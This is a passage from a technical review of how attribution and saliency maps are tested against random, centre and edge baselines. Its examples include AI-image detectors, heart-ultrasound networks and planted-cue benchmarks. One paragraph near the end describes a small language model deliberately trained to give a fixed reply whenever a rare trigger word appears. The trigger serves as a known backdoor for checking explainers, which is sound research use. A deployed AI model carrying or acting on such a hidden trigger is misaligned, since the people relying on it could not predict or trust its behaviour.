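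The twelve and eight passes are also uncorrected for the number of maps. Correcting for 17 comparisons would widen the intervals by half, which would still leave all of them above zero. The intervals treat each photograph as independent, although some of the edited ones share a background. When the team grouped photographs by scene for the localisation scores, the intervals widened by 5% to 64%. The largest increase would leave the interval for pooling decomposition only 0.002 above zero. With both adjustments, about four of the twelve would fail.

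### A missing baseline

Attention rollout came third on both sets of photographs, behind RISE and occlusion. This is surprisingly high for a method that uses only the encoder. It would produce the same map if the researchers had trained the head to tell cats from dogs. The estimates for RISE and occlusion are higher by 0.018 and 0.017 on the edited photographs and by 0.028 and 0.035 on the generated ones, but their intervals overlap with that of attention rollout on both sets.

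The published results therefore don't show that any explainer beats a map that ignores everything the detector learned about generated photographs. The edited or generated parts may stand out to any good image encoder. If a moderator wants to know what this detector in particular responded to, the baselines should include attention rollout, because it is much harder to beat than the centre map.

### Barely above random in the localisation test

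Integrated gradients scored 0.180 for pixel average precision and SmoothGrad 0.197, compared with 0.170 for the random map and 0.462 for the centre map. Integrated gradients covers 3% of the gap between the random and centre maps, and SmoothGrad covers 9%. Without a paired interval, we can't tell whether either method's margin over random is real. That uncertainty hardly matters to anyone who wants to find the edit, because the centre map, which is just a blob in the middle of the photograph, does far better than both methods.

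Yet both explainers passed the deletion test, which the centre map failed. This is compatible with their poor localisation, because the traces of AI generation may be spread across a photograph, so a detector can depend on pixels far from the middle of the edit. The requested region also matches the actual edit only loosely. For one of the three editing tools, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside it. The deletion result is therefore some evidence that the detector's output depends on the areas the two explainers mark, even though those areas are a poor indication of where the edit is.

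The region ensemble has the highest localisation score, at 0.466. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1, the ensemble scores 0.36 with the random map as the baseline and 0.01 with the centre map. Kuturin and colleagues rightly describe the ensemble as level with the centre map. In the pointing game, the edge map beat every explainer that produced a usable map for all 200 photographs, with 65% hits against 60.5% for occlusion.

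### What can spoil the reading

**The model may hardly react.** The team's earlier detector had learned to recognise how files were compressed, and it classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. No map beat the random map on them. On the 60 generated photographs, two of 13 maps did. Kuturin and colleagues note that two wins in 26 uncorrected comparisons is about what chance produces. (If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least two wins about 14% of the time.)

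They conclude that a ranking of explainers is a property of the detector. The earlier result may also reflect precision more than the explainers themselves. Attention rollout's advantage on the edited photographs was 0.24, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.56, so the test could not distinguish a useful map from a useless one. Before comparing explainers, it is worth checking that the model's output changes appreciably when a large part of the input is removed.

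**The choice of fill value may affect the score more than the choice of map.** On the earlier detector, object region did worse than the random map by 0.755 when the test blurred the removed parts, but better by 2.359 when the test filled them with the average colour. Both intervals included zero, so the reversal is uncertain. With the average colour, object region beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs, and its median advantage was −0.077. A few photographs produced the large mean. One interval, for object region against occlusion, did exclude zero, but a single photograph accounted for two thirds of the total difference. Reporting the median and the share of wins alongside the mean would expose such cases.

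The team tested the final detector with only one fill value. Their own standard requires more than one, so no explainer has fully met it. Occlusion also has an advantage, because it makes its map by blurring patches and the test blurs patches too.

Some maps may be empty, meaning they have no positive scores. RISE produced a map with at least one positive score for only 5 of the 200 edited photographs, and its localisation score of 0.459 comes from those five. It could still lead in the deletion test, which uses only the order of the scores, because negative scores can be ordered too. Another explainer returned only zeros for every photograph because of how the software handled attention. If a researcher leaves out photographs with empty maps, an explainer can look good by producing maps only for easy cases.

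Kuturin and colleagues also calculated scores that count as zero every empty map and every generated or edited photograph the detector missed. The detector caught 75 of the 200 edited photographs, and the region ensemble's score fell from 0.466 to 0.200 and the centre map's from 0.462 to 0.175. These scores measure the detector and the map together. To compare explainers alone, one could give an empty map the random map's score on that photograph, since an empty map doesn't rank any pixel above another.

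**An average can hide opposite results.** The centre map does best when the edit is large, because a large edit nearly always covers the middle of the photograph. The table gives the region ensemble's paired advantage over the centre map in pixel average precision, by edit size. It covers all 368 edited photographs and uses the earlier detector.

| Share of the photograph edited | Scenes | Paired advantage |
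|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 4 | −0.025 [−0.074, 0.011] |
| 1% to 5% | 71 | 0.098 [0.026, 0.169] |
| 5% to 15% | 113 | −0.031 [−0.087, 0.028] |
| 15% to 35% | 80 | −0.072 [−0.125, −0.023] |
| over 35% | 16 | −0.160 [−0.238, −0.093] |

The explainer and the centre map score equally overall, but the explainer does better on small edits and the centre map on large ones. With more large edits in the dataset, the centre map would have scored higher overall. The explainer's advantage on small edits is encouraging because these are the hardest to spot by eye. However, the target is also least precise for small edits, because 78 of the 101 photographs in that group came from the tool whose changes spilled over the most.

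An explainer can appear to lose to a baseline because its maps are misaligned with the photographs. The detector sees only a central square of each photograph, but the team's first scoring code stretched each map over the whole frame. Correcting this error raised the region ensemble's score from 0.398 to 0.489, while the centre map's score barely changed, from 0.497 to 0.491. It is therefore worth inspecting a few maps laid over their photographs before concluding that an explainer lost.

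**Related photographs may affect a close result.** The 368 edited photographs show only 217 distinct scenes. One of the region-based explainers trailed the centre map on small edits by 0.082, with an interval for the difference from −0.147 to −0.017. When the team grouped the photographs by scene, the deficit fell to 0.074 and the interval ran from −0.150 to 0.001, which includes zero. This was the only verdict that changed with grouping. The estimate changed because the grouped calculation gives each scene equal weight, whether it appears once or seven times.

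### What each outcome permits one to say

The examples below come from the deletion test on the final detector. LayerCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Outcome | What one can say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beats neither random scores nor the non-random baselines | This test gave no evidence that the map is better than chance. The map may still be informative if the sample was small or the model hardly reacted. | LayerCAM, on both sets |
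| Beats random scores but not every non-random baseline | The map's scores are related to something that matters in this test, but a simpler pattern, such as position, may explain the result. | Patch anomaly, on edited photographs |
| Beats all the baselines | With this model, metric and fill value, the map did better on these inputs than any of the chosen baselines. A baseline left off the list might still match it. | Occlusion, on both sets |

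## Testing whether the model uses what a map highlights

A localisation test compares an explainer's map with an outline that an expert drew without looking at the model, so an explainer can beat random scores, an edge map and an average mask and still provide little information about the model.

Overlap shows whether the map highlights the outlined region, but not whether the model's output would change if that region changed. Researchers have to intervene to measure this dependence. They can alter the region in real images, or plant a cue in the training data that the model has to use.

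A model can use a different region from the outlined one even when the right place to look seems obvious. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays. Networks trained on full X-rays did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they hid everything else. Other networks, given only X-rays with a rectangle covering the lungs, still reached an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. AUC is the probability that an X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the view of the X-ray reached 0.60.

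Some of this may be legitimate, because signs of certain conditions, such as an enlarged heart, lie outside the lungs. But a map that marked only the lungs would miss much of what these networks used.

### Replacing the heart chamber

Han and Kim measured both overlap and dependence in their heart ultrasound study. Their convolutional network and their video transformer each estimated the ejection fraction from clips of 32 frames. The maps came from Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and from an explainer that combines attention with gradients for the transformer. For each clip, they measured dependence as follows:

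1. Run the network on the intact clip and record its estimate, $\mathrm{EF}_0$.
2. Collect pixels from the ultrasound picture outside the left ventricle. Fill the ventricle's grid cells with random draws from these pixels in every frame, and record the new estimate, $\mathrm{EF}_{abl}$.
3. Starting again from the intact clip, fill an equal number of cells elsewhere in the same way, and record $\mathrm{EF}_{ctl}$.
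4. Subtract the second movement from the first:

$$u = |\mathrm{EF}_{abl} - \mathrm{EF}_0| - |\mathrm{EF}_{ctl} - \mathrm{EF}_0|$$

Suppose the estimates are 60% for the intact clip, 48% without the ventricle and 58% without the control cells. Removing the ventricle moves the estimate by 12 points and removing the control cells moves it by 2, so $u$ is 10 points and the ratio of the movements is 6. Han and Kim filled the removed areas with ultrasound texture because a black area would itself be a striking feature.

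A network that doesn't use the ventricle may use something else that the map correctly marks. Han and Kim therefore also replaced the highlighted cells outside the ventricle. The last column of the table gives the share of clips in which neither replacement had an appreciably larger effect than the control.

| Network and patients | Overlap, as a multiple of measured chance | Movement for ventricle ÷ movement for control | Neither region mattered |
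|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Convolutional, adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13% |
| Convolutional, children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17% |

In the transformer's 62% of clips, the maps still overlapped the ventricle 3.39 times as much as expected by chance, only slightly less than in the other clips. The extra check supported few additional maps, because the transformer used the highlighted region but not the ventricle in only 20 of 600 clips, and the convolutional network in 60 of 1,255.

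Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks the networks correctly but understates the gap between them, giving 18% instead of a factor of three. These two figures aren't really comparable. With a chance level of 0.164, even a perfect map would score only 6.1 times chance, while the ratio of movements has no upper limit and becomes very large if the control has little effect. The explainers also differed, which may account for part of the overlap gap.

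The ranking also fails when we include the children. The convolutional network's overlap is higher for children than for adults, but the network depends less on the ventricle for children. Subtracting chance instead of dividing by it would put all three rows in the right order, but three rows are too few to recommend that correction in general.

### Overlap in individual clips

A doctor looks at one clip at a time, so Han and Kim also tested whether high overlap identifies the clips in which the network depended on the ventricle. They labelled a clip as dependent if its $u$ was above a cutoff, and calculated how often a dependent clip had higher overlap than one that was not. This AUC was 0.52 for the transformer and 0.67 for the convolutional network on adults, so the transformer's overlap in a clip gave almost no information about whether it had depended on the ventricle. Cutoffs from the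 50th to the 80th percentile gave similar results.

Random variation in the replacement pixels can't explain this. Han and Kim ran two independent batches of replacements, $A$ and $B$, with new pixels and new control cells each time, and calculated the reliability of the combined result:

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}\left((A+B)/2\right)}$$

A value of 1 would mean that both batches gave every clip the same $u$. The measured values ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. High reliability shows that the procedure is repeatable, but a flaw shared by every repetition would not lower the reliability.

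Han and Kim recommend reporting this AUC, partly because it varied little between three training runs of the transformer. But all three values were about 0.51, and an AUC will stay near 0.5 in every run if overlap carries no information, so its stability is weak evidence that it is a better measure.

### Why two frames gave the opposite answer

The experts had outlined the ventricle in only two frames of each clip, when it was fullest and when it was emptiest, so a natural test is to replace it only in those frames. When Han and Kim did this, the transformer's estimate moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0182 when they replaced the control cells. In 95% of clips, neither region mattered. By itself, this result would suggest that the transformer ignores the ventricle.

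However, the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, and the frames next to the altered ones showed it at nearly the same size. As in the photograph with two dogs, the remaining evidence was enough. Testing whether the network needs the ventricle, rather than just those two frames, requires replacing the ventricle in every frame.

The maps spread their scores almost evenly over time, and the two outlined frames got slightly less than an even share (0.985 times). Han and Kim count this as a failure to find the frames that define the ejection fraction. But if the network's output doesn't depend on any particular pair of frames, an even spread may be the correct explanation.

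### Problems with the control region

Filling the ventricle probably made it brighter as well as scrambling its structure, because blood looks dark on ultrasound and the replacement pixels came from outside the ventricle and excluded the very darkest ones. Filling the control cells should have changed their brightness less, because the replacement pixels came from the same kind of tissue. Part of the ventricle's effect may therefore come from the change in brightness, which the control would not fully account for.

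Han and Kim write that their test would miss a network that relies only on the position of the dark area. This fill removes the dark area, so the test would be more likely to detect such a network.

The control cells also differ in shape from the ventricle, which is one compact region. Han and Kim drew them at random from the rest of the grid, which can include the black corners around the ultrasound picture. A better control would be a compact block of the same shape inside the picture. Repeating the test with another fill value would also help, since Picard and colleagues found that the fill value can change how explainers rank in a deletion test.

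Han and Kim acknowledge that, even with a perfect control, replacing the ventricle might not reveal that a prediction depends on the ventricle's size. The network might infer that size from the surrounding muscle, in which case the replacement would have little effect.

### Planting a cue that the network has to use

With real images, nobody knows in advance what the network uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by changing the training data:

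1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign each photograph a new label, 0 or 1, by coin flip. The birds no longer predict the label.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph labelled 1.
3. Train a network and test it on new photographs prepared in the same way. Without the artefact it could be right only about half the time, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the artefact.

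If the researchers instead keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, the expected accuracy without the artefact is at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. This step corrects a weakness in earlier tests, which planted a predictive background but left the foreground predictive too. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on one such dataset and found that it could classify the images from either the background or the foreground alone.

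They measured the share of each map's total score that fell in the region where the artefact could appear. That region also counts in photographs without the artefact, because the artefact's absence is evidence for the other label. A perfect map scores close to 100%, and a random map scores the region's share of the image area.

Of 100 networks trained with five kinds of artefact, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP was the best of the five explainers tested on these 70, and put an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image. On a scale where a random map scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1, this is 0.48. SHAP did better with more visible artefacts, which people are most likely to notice without help.

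The results for text were worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the others. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, so random scores would give them 7.9% of the total score. Attention gave them 8.6% in the first network and an average of 10.3% over 11 training runs.

In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. On average they received 12.0% of the attention, while the useless articles in the first half received 12.6%. This result may overstate attention's failure, because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. Attention to the word next to an article could therefore reflect the article's influence.

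### A watermark that the network never saw in training

A high score on a planted cue can also be misleading if the cue stands out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each species, and the third had none. The network trained on the first version used the watermark, because its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

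All five explainers marked the watermark strongly for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. Whether a photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, but whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a Laplace filter, another edge detector.

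So an explainer should mark a planted cue more strongly for a network that uses it than for one that doesn't. The second network is a baseline much like the randomised network, except that it has learned the rest of the task.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mostly on what stands out in the picture and very little on what the network learned. That conclusion seems too strong. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output somewhat, and a map that highlighted it wasn't entirely wrong. Removing the watermark and measuring how much each network's output changed would show how different the maps should be.

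### Rules that involve several objects

A watermark is a single cue, but real networks may combine several. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) made black 64 by 64 pixel images containing up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. They trained networks on seven labelling rules, then tested each network on every combination of objects its rule covered to confirm that it followed the rule. Under one simple rule, the label depended only on whether the large box was present. Under a more complex rule, it depended on the small box if the large box was present, and on the letter otherwise.

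An explainer passed if more than half of its map's total score fell on the objects that mattered. On the simple rules, most explainers passed on average, though plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. On the complex rules, only one explainer passed for every combination of objects, and it did so on only one rule. Integrated gradients marked essentially every object, whatever the rule.

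Kim and colleagues include random scores and an edge map but give no numbers for them, so the percentages here are calculated expectations. If the large box is the relevant object, random scores put 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of their total on it. If it is also the only object, a Sobel filter puts about 48% on it and most of the rest just outside its outline. So an edge filter nearly passes on the easiest images without using the network.

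The pass mark can also be too strict. If a map gives each of the box's 100 pixels a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.03, the box stands out clearly but gets only 45% of the total, because there are so many other pixels. This may partly explain why every explainer's worst result was far below the pass mark, even on simple rules, when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. They regard the scores on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit for real photographs.

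Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, compared 16 explainers with edge filters on images containing planted shapes made of four blocks. Against smoothly varying noise, a Laplace filter beat nearly all the explainers when the shapes could move and rotate, and also when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. The researchers caution that the moving shapes stood out more than most real objects do. The new explainer in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) clearly beat the other explainers on moving shapes against this noise but did no better than the edge filters.

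### Networks with known mechanisms

A trained network may solve a task in an unexpected way, for example by using only part of a planted shape. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem for tabular data by setting the networks' weights by hand. They didn't report results for random scores.

The tests exposed a bug in a widely used library's version of DeepLift. It gave large scores to features that had no effect on the prediction, with a mean error of 62.9. Correcting how the library applied the method reduced the mean error to zero.

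However, knowing the mechanism doesn't always settle what the correct scores are. In one of the networks built by Lee and colleagues, a switch can cancel a feature. Suppose the feature would add 5 to the output but the switch is on, so the output is 0. They define the correct scores by removing the switch first and then the feature, which gives −5 for the switch and 5 for the feature. Integrated gradients gives both a score of 0, which is hard to defend. SHAP averages over both orders of removal, which gives −2.5 and 2.5. This counts as an error in the benchmark, although it is an equally reasonable way to divide the credit.

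Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a rare trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured the share of each explainer's score that went to the trigger. Removing each part of the prompt in turn and recording the effect gave a perfect 1.00, while integrated gradients got 0.04. If the trigger made up 4 of 100 tokens, random positive scores would also get about 0.04.

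The perfect result came from a version of the model trained so heavily on the trigger that it solved only 8% of a set of maths problems. The best explainer scored only 0.08 on another version, which solved about 51% of the problems, like the original model. The heavier training made the right answer clearer, but it also made the model less like one that people would use.

### From planted cues to real models

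*AttributionLab* (2023), which also uses synthetic tests, acknowledges that they may look primitive beside real data but defends them as a controlled way to check explainers before use. Synthetic tests are better at exposing bad explainers than at certifying good ones. There is little reason to trust an explainer to find a faint sign of disease if it can't find a watermark on which the network depends entirely. But an explainer that does find the watermark may be responding to its sharp edges rather than to the network's dependence on it.

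Planted cues can also be stranger than real ones. One artefact in the bird study was a colour shift along a vertical stripe. An explainer that handles this badly might still work well on ordinary objects, so the planted cue should resemble evidence that the real model is likely to use.

Zhou and colleagues recommend such a trial run before explaining the real model. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, in which Bastings and colleagues insert known shortcut words and confirm that the model uses them before testing the explainer. A hospital could add a faint marker to its training scans and train one network for which the marker predicts the diagnosis and another for which it doesn't. If an explainer highlights the marker equally strongly for both networks, the hospital can reject that explainer. If the explainer passes, the hospital still has to replace the highlighted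 regions in real scans and check that this changes the real model's output more than replacing control regions does.
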